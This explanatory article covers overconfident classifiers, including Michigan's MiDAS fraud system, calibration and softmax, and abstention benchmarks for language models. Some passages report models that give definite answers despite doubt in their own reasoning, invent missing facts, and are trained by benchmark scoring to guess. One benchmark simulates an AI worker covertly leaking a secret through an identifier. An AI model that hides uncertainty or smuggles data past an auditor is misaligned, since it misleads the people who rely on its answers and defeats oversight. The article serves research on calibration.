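# Overconfident classifiers: wrong decisions on incomplete or ambiguous input, and abstention as a remedy

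## What it means for a classifier to be confidently wrong

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It might label a tumour "malignant" or "benign", an email "spam" or "not spam", or a benefit claim "fraud" or "no fraud". Some classifiers are small sets of hand-written rules, and others are large language models instructed to choose from a list. Most have to choose a label even when the input lacks a necessary fact, fits several labels or contradicts itself. A classifier is confidently wrong when it chooses the wrong label and its output doesn't indicate any uncertainty.

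### Michigan's fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013, in part to find people who had collected unemployment benefits by fraud. MiDAS applied fixed rules and did not learn from data. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described its "logic trees", if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor coded.

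MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the eligibility that claimants had asserted. Where the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they used the online system and 14 if they used paper. If no answer came, the rules produced a finding that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even when the claimant had indicated that any false information was unintentional. According to the court, MiDAS had no programming that could determine intent.

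Missing wage data also became evidence. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, while people claim benefits by the week. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to "prorate earnings" when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. This averaging can make someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appear to have done both at the same time. Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs in *Cahoo*, received a notice listing wages of exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency demanded repayment of $4,706 in benefits for those thirteen weeks, plus a penalty of four times that amount. Cole later signed a consent judgment admitting fraud, so her case is a good example of the averaging but not of a false accusation.

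Recipients learned very little from the forms, which are reproduced in a second opinion in the same case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021). The questionnaire's wording was "a question of eligibility and/or qualification", with no statement of the suspicion and no warning that the agency would treat a missing reply as fraud. The later fraud notice read "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information". A companion notice explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but neither notice gave any reason for the finding of intent. The judge held that the questionnaires did not give adequate notice. In 2023 a federal appeals court, in an opinion that FindLaw publishes as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, gave two agency supervisors immunity without deciding whether the forms violated constitutional due process.

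Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014 and took Bauserman's tax refund the following June, despite a timely protest. In September 2015, the agency read what Bauserman had submitted, declared its own findings "null and void" and returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

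The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and then reviewed the old ones. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published by its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, reports that reviewers examined 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. They reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer alone had decided, and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator. The human step evidently helped, though less than one might hope. Staff could also decide cases, but they used the same logic trees as the computer.

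A higher figure, 93%, is widely cited. Michigan Public, in *State review* (2016), reported it from an earlier, partial review, and the Associated Press (2017) attributed it to U.S. Representative Sander Levin. According to the 2021 opinion, the state never produced the audit report that the plaintiffs gave as its source. The 85% figure is safer to use because it comes from the state's own completed count.

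By the state's account, most claimants in the reversed cases had received money they were not eligible for but had not meant to defraud anyone, so neither figure is a count of innocent people. Fraud requires both an overpayment and intent, and the wage records were evidence only about the overpayment. Averaging the wages made even that evidence less reliable. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency traced 72% of its reversals in cases with some staff involvement to averaged quarterly wages, a practice the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed. Reviewers reversed those findings unless the employer could supply a weekly breakdown, and employers often would not. For many files, then, the accurate result in 2014 would have been that the evidence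 was inconclusive, and it was still inconclusive in 2017.

The state said its reviews led to more than $20.8 million in refunds. A separate class action over the system ended in January 2024, when Michigan's Court of Claims gave final approval to a $20 million settlement (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The case had about 3,000 plaintiffs, according to Carr (*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). Michigan has also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

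### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

The court's account of MiDAS includes no number for how certain a finding was. Most classifiers that learn from examples do produce one. They compute a score for every possible label and output the label with the highest score. That score is the classifier's confidence, and it is meant to be the probability that the label is right. A decision threshold is the minimum score at which an operator lets a label take effect. An agency might set the threshold for opening a fraud case at 50% or at 95%.

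A label alone leaves out much of the classifier's uncertainty. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a system that reads eye scans for retinal disease. It would classify a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease and a patient with a 30% chance both as probably healthy, but a doctor would want to treat them very differently.

That only works if the stated confidence can be taken at face value. Accuracy is the share of cases a classifier labels correctly. Calibration is a separate property, which measures how closely the classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it labels with 80% confidence should turn out correct. A classifier is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than the share of cases it gets right.

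Take ten benefit claims. A classifier gets nine right and one wrong, and states 99% confidence every time. Its accuracy is 90%, which many agencies would be glad of. Its calibration is bad, because 99% implies one mistake in a hundred and it made one in ten. (Nobody could measure calibration on ten real cases. The numbers are small to keep the arithmetic visible.)

Now suppose another classifier gets the same nine right but assigns 90% confidence to all ten. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a reviewer find the mistake, because the wrong label has the same score as the right ones. A more useful classifier would assign 100% to eight claims, all correctly labelled, and 50% to the other two, of which it gets one right. Its accuracy is still 90% and its calibration is still perfect, but the reviewer now knows which two files to check. Much of the difficulty with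 overconfident systems lies in getting scores that identify the doubtful cases as well as being right on average.

Rudner and Toner point out that a standard classifier has to divide a total score of one among its labels. In their example, a system that reads postcodes encounters a squashed insect where a digit should be. The system has ten labels, "0" to "9", and no way to register that none of them applies.

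### Defects in the input, and gaps in the model

Input can be defective in three ways.

Incomplete input lacks a fact that the decision needs. For example, a quarterly wage total of $9,000 doesn't show which weeks the claimant worked. But some missing facts don't affect the decision. If the quarterly total is zero, the claimant earned nothing in any week, even if the weekly breakdown is missing. Such a case is determinable, meaning that its label would be the same whatever the missing facts turned out to be.

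Ambiguous input fits more than one label. For example, a claimant who is asked on a form why their job ended writes, "There was nothing left for me there, so Friday was my last day." That could describe a layoff or a resignation. The claimant has filled in every box, but the answer doesn't show which label is correct.

Input is contradictory when parts of it support opposing labels. Michelle Davison, another *Cahoo* plaintiff, applied for benefits citing a layoff, but the former employer told the agency that Davison had quit. Each statement is clear enough, but at least one must be wrong.

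Each problem needs a different fix. An employer can supply missing weekly wages, and a claimant can explain an unclear sentence. A conflict between two documents is harder to resolve, because a third document settles it only if there is some reason to trust that document.

A classifier can also fail on a file with none of these faults, because of something it never learned. Suppose a system trained only on people with regular monthly salaries is given a complete and accurate record from a fishing crew whose members take a share of each catch. An experienced examiner could decide the claim from that record. The system lacks knowledge that training on more records like this one could supply, whereas no amount of training can recover weekly wages that are missing from a form.

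Machine-learning researchers draw nearly the same contrast between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, gives the common explanation that people can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. However, aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given input. Missing weekly wages, for example, create aleatoric uncertainty for a classifier that sees only the form. Better training would not reduce it, but a phone call to the employer might remove it.

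Even a very good model should sometimes be unsure. If 40% of people who submit identical forms worked during the weeks they claimed for, the best estimate from the form alone is a 40% chance that the claimant worked, and the form does not justify 97% confidence in either label.

### Epistemic silence and abstention

Epistemic silence means giving a decision with no sign that the input was insufficient to settle it. The term is not established, and "silence" can mislead because some writers use it for the opposite behaviour. Schuster quotes Ferri and Hernández-Orallo, who wrote in 2004 that people call an expert wise "when she prefers to be silent" and asks others rather than make a mistake. Silence in their sense is declining to answer, whereas here the system answers without indicating that the evidence is incomplete. "Epistemic" is also broader here than in "epistemic uncertainty", because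 it covers doubt that comes from the form as well as doubt that comes from the model's training.

Epistemic silence and overconfidence often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The Michigan notices were epistemically silent but stated no confidence. A well-calibrated 70% can also be epistemically silent, because a reader cannot tell from the number alone whether the remaining 30% reflects a hard case or a missing page that someone could obtain. An explanation may not reveal the gap either. The agency explained its overpayment findings, but the explanation did nothing to resolve the question of intent.

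The main remedy is abstention, in which the classifier reports that it is not returning a label. Schuster, a philosopher, compares this to suspension of judgment, which philosophers treat as a neutral attitude alongside belief and disbelief. On this account, a question such as "Is this tumour malignant or benign?" has a defined set of answers, and an abstaining system can give a response outside that set, such as "I do not know". Whether it should abstain in a given case depends on how harmful a wrong label would be compared with a withheld one.

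Schuster separates the reasons a system may abstain from the methods for building in abstention. A system may abstain because the input is an outlier, too unlike anything in the training data, such as a cat shown to a dog-breed classifier. It may also abstain because more than one label looks likely. Schuster calls this second case ambiguity, using the word more broadly than it is used above. One of Schuster's examples, a dog with the size of a retriever and the coat of a Labrador, is closer to contradictory evidence.

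Abstention can be "attached" to an ordinary classifier as a separate component or "merged" into the classifier itself. An attached component can screen inputs before classification, which suits outliers, or check the classifier's confidence afterwards and block any label whose confidence falls below a threshold. In a merged system, abstention is one more output, and the system learns during training when to produce it, for instance from blurred photographs that people have labelled "abstention".

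Both designs have problems described earlier. A confidence check relies on the confidence being accurate, so an overconfident classifier will pass it with a wrong label. As for hand-labelled examples, Rudner and Toner doubt that developers can collect enough to cover everything that might belong under "none of the above". The system learns to abstain only on the kinds of bad input its developers anticipated.

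Incomplete input can easily fall outside both of Schuster's reasons, particularly once an earlier step has filled the gap. Thirteen weeks at $733.45 look like an ordinary steady job, so the record is not an outlier and is far from the border between working and not working. A component that examined only the finished record would have little reason to stop it, because the averaging had removed the evidence that anything was missing.

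## How training makes a classifier sure of itself

Michigan's rules turned a quarterly total into thirteen identical weekly wages. A classifier that learns from examples can produce the same false precision without anyone writing a rule for it. This happens partly because of the formula that converts its internal scores into percentages, and partly because training favours ever larger gaps between those scores.

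### From scores to percentages

A neural-network classifier typically computes one raw score for each label. A score can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a label = exp(its score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all labels

exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Suppose a classifier has to record why a claimant's last job ended, and its only labels are "layoff", "resignation" and "dismissal".

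| Scores | Layoff | Resignation | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 10, 5, 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 102, 101, 100 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| −50, −53, −55 | 95% | 5% | 0.6% |

Multiplying every score by five raises "layoff" from 67% to 99.3% but does not change the ranking of the labels. Two networks can therefore choose the same label for every input, and so have the same accuracy, while one is far more confident than the other.

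Softmax percentages depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 100 to every score multiplies each term in the formula by exp(100), and that factor cancels. A network might well produce high scores for all three labels on a file full of conflicting evidence and low scores for all three on a nearly empty one, but softmax can give both files the same percentages. Scores of 100, 100 and 100 give each label a third, and so do scores of 0, 0 and 0.

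The probabilities of the listed labels must also add up to 100%. If a claimant's fixed-term contract ran out, none of the three labels fits, and a network might reasonably give all of them very low scores, such as −50, −53 and −55. Softmax still converts these scores to a 95% chance of a layoff, because "layoff" has the highest score of the three. Rudner and Toner's postcode reader has the same problem with the squashed insect.

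### Why training keeps raising the scores

During training, a network classifies examples whose correct labels the developer has, and an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce a penalty. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, also called log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the claimant really was laid off, scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce a penalty of 0.41. Multiplying the scores by five reduces the penalty to 0.007, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to 0.00005. The penalty never reaches zero, so multiplying the scores by a larger number always reduces it further.

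Mistakes on the training cases limit this growth. If the claimant had resigned, the penalty would be 1.41 with the original scores and 5.01 with scores five times as large. As long as the network gets some training cases wrong, larger scores lower the penalty a little on the correct cases and raise it a lot on the others, so the total penalty is lowest when the scores are moderate in size. Once the network labels every training case correctly, increasing the scores always lowers the total penalty.

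Log loss is a sensible penalty because, averaged over all possible cases, it is lowest when the network's probabilities are the true ones. It leads to overconfidence when it is applied to a limited set of examples that a large network can memorise.

A network must give identical forms the same output. If 40% of the claimants who submit them were working, log loss is lowest when that output is 40%. But real forms also carry names, dates and claim numbers, which a large enough network can use to tell the forms apart and memorise each outcome. It then makes no errors on the training set, but log loss still falls as the outputs move closer to 0% or 100%, so training keeps pushing them that way. Nothing in the training has favoured an output of 40% for a new claimant with the same work history.

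### Overconfident image classifiers, and a partial repair

Researchers in 2005 found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on tasks with two labels. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that this was no longer true. Their main example compares a 5-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network designed in 2016, both trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

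They measured the mismatch as expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted the predictions into 15 bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its band. Most of their 19 combinations of network and dataset had calibration errors between 4% and 10%. The table gives the errors for six of these combinations, before and after a correction called temperature scaling.

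| Network and task | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| 5-layer LeNet, CIFAR-100 photographs | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 photographs | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| 50-layer ResNet, 200 bird species | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| 152-layer ResNet, ImageNet photographs | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Text network, 20 categories of news | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Text network, Reuters articles | 0.85% | 0.91% |

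Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated even where they made fewer mistakes. So were networks trained with little weight decay, a penalty on large internal weights that developers were using less and less. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that these relationships are causal. But one of their training runs closely fits the memorisation account. Late in the run, a 110-layer network's log loss on unseen photographs got worse while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. A developer interested only in accuracy would have been right to keep training, even though the network's probabilities were getting worse.

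Temperature scaling undoes the inflation after training by dividing every score by a single number, the temperature. Dividing scores of 10, 5 and 0 by a temperature of 5 gives 2, 1 and 0 again, and confidence drops from 99.3% to 67%. The developer picks the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases held back from training. The network does make mistakes on those cases, so oversized scores raise the loss, and the best temperature shrinks them. Scaling doesn't change the top label, so accuracy stays the same.

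Adjusting a single number, the temperature, worked surprisingly well in these tests and beat more elaborate corrections on the image tasks. But it applies the same correction to every case, so it can only fix the general level of confidence. With two labels, the cases stay in the same order of confidence, so a reviewer who pulls the least confident tenth of the files will pull the same files before and after the correction. If a file with a missing page scored as high as a complete one before, it still will. The method also assumes that future cases resemble the ones used to set the temperature.

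The link between size and overconfidence has since weakened. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the most recent image classifiers it tested were among the best calibrated, especially those without the convolutional layers used in Guo's image networks. The claim that modern networks are generally overconfident is therefore out of date. Whether a particular network is overconfident depends on its design and training, and finding out requires measuring it.

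### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier that is well calibrated on familiar inputs can still be overconfident on unfamiliar ones. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common kind, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. These networks consist of layers of units that pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero.

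According to the theorem, if you multiply every number in almost any input by a factor α, the network's confidence in one of its labels approaches 100% as α goes to infinity. The only condition is that, in each of the regions described next, no two labels' scores change with the input in exactly the same way. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it.

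The proof uses the fact that each ReLU unit either passes its number through or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, every score is a straight-line function of the input. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own straight-line formula for the scores. Multiplying an input by a growing factor α may move it across some boundaries, but it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. The scores then grow in proportion to α, and so do the gaps between them. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so increasing α has the same effect as multiplying the scores by ever larger numbers.

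A single typing error can make a classifier almost certain. Suppose a network has one input, a weekly wage, and in its outermost region the score for "fraud" exceeds the score for "no fraud" by 0.002 times the wage. At $500 the gap is 1, and the network is 73% confident of fraud. If a clerk types an extra zero, the gap becomes 10 and confidence rises to 99.995%, even though a wage of $5,000 a week may be unlike anything in the training data and a careful examiner would suspect a mistake.

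Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the scores by 5 only means that an input has to be five times as far from the training data to get the same confidence. Hein and colleagues point out that rejecting low-confidence inputs fails too, since the classifier assigns its highest confidence to these distant inputs.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the theorem doesn't directly cover photographs, although Hein and colleagues note that the same technique can produce confident but meaningless predictions there too. Wages, debts and counts have no upper limit unless someone programs one.

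Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored examples, by contrast spread their probability almost evenly over the labels when the input is far from all of them. For ordinary networks, they proposed adding images of random noise during training and penalising any confident answer to them. On image tasks, this sharply lowered confidence on noise, and to some extent on real images from unrelated collections, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

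### Language models and the reward for guessing

A language model also ends in a softmax over all the word fragments that could come next. Its first training stage, pretraining, uses log loss on a huge body of text, yet often produces good calibration rather than runaway confidence.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training should leave a large language model calibrated, at least in the limited sense that its likely responses occur about as often as its probabilities imply. If the model were not calibrated in this sense, scaling the probabilities of those responses up or down would lower its log loss. A large model can easily learn such a simple adjustment, so training would not have finished. The argument doesn't rule out overconfidence in an image classifier that has memorised its training set, because larger scores always lower that classifier's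 training loss. Text is harder to memorise because the same opening words continue in many different ways, and a model that puts all its probability on one continuation incurs a high loss whenever a different one follows.

Even a calibrated model makes errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. In principle, the model could respond "I don't know" in these cases, but later training doesn't teach it to.

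That later training, called post-training, turns a text predictor into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Post-training can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

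One explanation is the way language models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better than abstaining. This holds however uncertain the model is, unless the grader deducts points for wrong answers.

For example, suppose a test has 100 four-option questions. Two models can each answer 60 correctly and would have to guess on the other 40. The one that abstains on those 40 scores 60. The one that guesses gets about 10 more right by luck and scores about 70, and its roughly 30 confident errors lose it no points. Anyone choosing between them by score will pick the one that guesses.

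Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fairly good answer containing a fabrication.

Unlike right-or-wrong marking, log loss depends on the probability the model gave the right answer. When the model answers wrongly, the loss is 4.6 if it gave the right answer a 1% chance, but only 0.9 if it gave it 40%. Right-or-wrong marking treats the two mistakes as equal, so it does not reward the model for being less confident in a wrong answer.

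The mathematics of the argument is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It is still unclear how strongly benchmark scoring shapes the models. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI and are well placed to know what developers optimise for, but the paper contains no experiment that tests whether changing the scoring changes a model's behaviour. Better evidence comes from tests that put unanswerable questions to the same model at different stages of its training.

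### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest such test, *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others are out of date, unclear about what the user wants, or missing a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when the user wants its dose of a drug prescribed per kilogram. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in existing test problems.

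A second language model judged whether each response was an abstention. Abstentions included saying "I don't know", pointing out what was missing, and answering only part of the question. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Across 20 models, larger ones were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones. Recall ranged from near-perfect on a set of questions that nobody can answer to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details.

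Reasoning models get extra training to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24% lower on average after reasoning training. It fell even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training raises accuracy. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat on one dataset and got worse on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

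Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general claim, but a third comparison in the same paper supports it and bears more directly on the scoring argument. Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. In the early stages, the models learn first to imitate good answers and then from data on which answers are preferred. These stages improved abstention on most types of question, but not on problems with missing context. Abstention got worse during the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that models learn to be definite from such a clear-cut reward. Their data fit that explanation but don't rule out others.

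The models often detect the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the written reasoning than in the final answers, which were frequently definitive despite this doubt. Sometimes a model invented the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. In these cases the answer leaves out the doubt, and a user who reads only the answer has no way to detect it.

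Newer open models still show the effect. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of small and medium-sized models from six families. Taken together, the ordinary versions handled unanswerable questions better than answerable ones. The reasoning versions did worse on the unanswerable questions, even when the prompt warned that information might be missing. They also abstained less reliably than the 83 people who took a short version of the test. Typically, the model identified the missing information within the first quarter of its reasoning but carried on. The team substantially improved several of the models by training them with a different reward, so reasoning does not have to make models worse at handling unanswerable questions.

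Less is known about the big commercial models. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested three of them on six AbstentionBench datasets. On mathematics problems with missing information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 abstained 62% of the time and GPT-5.2 68%. All three still answered about a third of these problems, though their abstentions didn't come from general caution, since none of them abstained on a solvable problem. On questions whose answers might have changed since training, the abstention rates were 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for Gemini 3. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model in nine setups, using questions with images. None closed even half the gap to its estimate of how often a human expert would abstain.

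How certain a model appears can depend on which answers it is allowed to give. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested Claude models on scientific tasks with accompanying data, then on the same tasks without the data. When the data were missing and none of the listed options allowed the model to decline, Claude Sonnet 5 still chose the answer in the original key 89% of the time, presumably by relying on general knowledge or clues in the question. When the list included an option stating that the data were insufficient, Sonnet 5 chose it 46% of the time without the data and never when the data were present. The list without that option had hidden considerable doubt, though around half of the model's answers still matched the original key even when it could decline.

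Unlike AbstentionBench, these tests of commercial models don't compare any model with a version of itself that lacks reasoning training. They show that fairly recent models still answer many questions they shouldn't, but not how much of that is due to reasoning training. The developers have since released newer models.

### Calibration against known probabilities

A company either defaults on its debts or doesn't, so nobody can verify that a predicted 12% chance of default was right for that company. One can only collect many companies rated at 12% and count the defaults. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by simulating the cases. They wrote the rules that determine each outcome, hid some of the facts, and calculated the exact probability given the facts that remained visible. Models read a short memo about each case and state a probability.

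One of the three simulations is an audit for leaks. An AI worker gives each report a random 16-letter identifier. In half of the cases, it leaks a secret letter by writing it at a particular position in the identifier. The auditor knows only that the secret is one of m letters, and finds one of those letters at that position. A match is certain if the worker leaked the secret and has a chance of m in 26 if it didn't, so the probability of a leak is 26 ÷ (26 + m). The auditor should be 96% sure of a leak if it knows the exact letter, 87% sure with four candidates, and 76% sure with eight. Unlike in most real decisions, it is known exactly how much less confident the auditor should be when a fact is missing.

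The other simulations cover company defaults and the acceptance of papers in peer review. Dai and colleagues tested 16 models with 25 solved examples each. Eight were ordinary generative models, and eight were "decision models", which return a probability directly. They scored the models by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the log loss beyond what the true probabilities would give, so a perfect score is zero. If the true probability is 50%, a stated 79% gives a divergence of about 0.2 and a stated 87% about 0.4. Stated probabilities of 21% and 13% give the same two scores, so the measure shows how far off a model is but cannot separate overconfidence from excessive caution.

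GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in the peer review simulation, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two. More expensive models didn't reliably give better probabilities.

More evidence didn't reliably help either. In a separate run on the peer-review cases, a decision model called Jev improved from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model, worsened from 0.199 to 0.411. According to the benchmark's published figures, about 24% of the simulated papers are accepted, so a person who answered "24%" for every paper without reading any would score roughly 0.36. Luna's answers were on average further from the truth than that constant guess, even though it had 50 solved examples from which to estimate the acceptance rate.

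## Missing information and what the system puts in its place

Dai and colleagues could calculate the right probability for each simulated case because they knew how likely every hidden fact was. The same calculation works for a real file with a missing fact if someone can estimate those likelihoods. Many systems skip this calculation and fill in a single plausible value, which can make them far too confident.

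### Averaging the predictions

Suppose a benefits agency wants to know whether it overpaid a claimant who left the question "Did you have a second job?" blank. Among claimants whose files are otherwise the same, 30% had a second job. The agency overpaid 90% of those who did and 5% of those who didn't.

The correct prediction is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is:

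probability of the event = sum, over all possible values of the missing fact, of (probability of that value, given the known facts) × (probability of the event, given that value and the known facts)

In this case it is 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 5% = 30.5%.

"No" is the more likely answer, and a system that fills it in predicts a 5% chance of overpayment. The label is "not overpaid" whether or not the system fills in the answer, so filling it in doesn't reduce accuracy. But the system reports 95% confidence in that label when the information in the file supports only 69.5%. Over a thousand such files, a reader who trusted the reported confidence would expect 50 wrong labels, but there would be about 305.

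Some systems fill the gap with an average instead. If "no" is 0 and "yes" is 1, the average is 0.3. A logistic model passes a straight-line score through the two-label version of softmax. If it gives 5% at 0 and 90% at 1, it gives about 20% at 0.3. That is closer to the correct 30.5%, but it would match only if the probability rose in a straight line between 0 and 1.

Michigan's agency made a similar mistake when it prorated wages. It averaged the wages and applied its rules once, to the average. It should have applied the rules to each possible set of weekly wages and averaged the outcomes.

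Australia's Robodebt scheme also substituted estimates for missing information about welfare recipients' incomes. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian financial regulator's overview of the public inquiry, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging" until November 2019. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

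A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop work and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging assigns A$500 of income to every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$300, the student appears to owe A$100 for every fortnight on benefits, but actually owes nothing. An expert who wrote a report for the inquiry explained in The Conversation that averaging assumes steady earnings all year, which is unlikely for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

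### Blanks that look like answers

Many databases require a value in every field, so a blank gets a default. An unanswered question becomes "no", or an unknown wage becomes zero. The record then looks the same as that of someone who really answered "no" or earned nothing.

Training on such records doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agency has 1,000 old files, and 200 claimants left the second-job question blank for no particular reason. Of the other 800, 240 answered "yes" and 560 "no". If the database stores the blanks as "no", 760 files show that answer. Overpayments occurred in 28 of the real "no" files and 61 of the blank ones, so the classifier learns an overpayment rate of 89 in 760, or about 12%, for "no" answers.

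That figure is perfectly calibrated across all 760 files, but it is more than twice the true rate for the claimants who answered and well under half the true rate for those who didn't. Storing "unknown" as a third answer would let the classifier learn a rate of 5% for claimants who answered and 30.5% for those who didn't.

People also leave questions blank for reasons connected to the answer. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". The weights in the formula then have to describe the claimants who left the question blank, not claimants in general. Suppose 60% of people with a second job skip the question, but only 20% of people without one do. Out of 1,000 claimants, 180 of the 300 with second jobs leave it blank, and so do 140 of the 700 without. A claimant who leaves it blank now has a 56% chance of having a second job and a 53% chance of an overpayment, so the label changes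 as well as the probability. In other settings, a missing value can be a good sign, since a doctor may skip a blood test because the patient looks well.

A blank can therefore be evidence, as Michigan's agency assumed when it treated an unanswered questionnaire as a sign of fraud. The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest people fail to reply. An agency would have to measure that rate, and measure it again after changing the form, because more honest people will leave a question blank if it is easier to overlook.

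### Filling in, then predicting

Filling in missing values is nevertheless standard practice, and it can work. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) proved in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* that a system that fills every gap and then learns from the completed data reaches the best possible predictions, given unlimited data and a flexible enough learner. This holds for almost any method of filling in, even a crude one, and whatever the reason the data are missing.

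The proof is geometric. A file with only two measurements, a wage and a number of hours, can be plotted as a point on a plane. Complete files scatter across the plane, but if a formula fills in missing wages from the hours, all the files with a missing wage land on one curve. A complete file almost never lands exactly on that curve, so the learner can distinguish the filled-in files by their position and learn a separate prediction for them, which will be the weighted average described above.

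This argument fails for a yes-or-no fact, because a filled-in "no" is identical to a real one. The theorem doesn't cover such facts, since it assumes measurements that vary continuously. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) gives the general condition that the learner must be able to "de-impute", or work out whether a value was originally missing. The learner can't do this in the 1,000 benefit files.

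The theorem also requires the learner to train on filled-in data. An agency might instead train on complete files and fill gaps only in new ones. Le Morvan and colleagues show that this generally gives the wrong answer, even if the agency knows the true relationship for complete files and fills each gap with the best possible estimate. The 20% from the logistic model is an example. The error is small if the other facts nearly determine the missing one, or if the prediction changes almost linearly with it. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) draws the same distinction. It also shows that filling in the mean can be entirely adequate for prediction if the learner trains on the filled-in data, although statisticians have long criticised the method because it weakens the correlations in a dataset.

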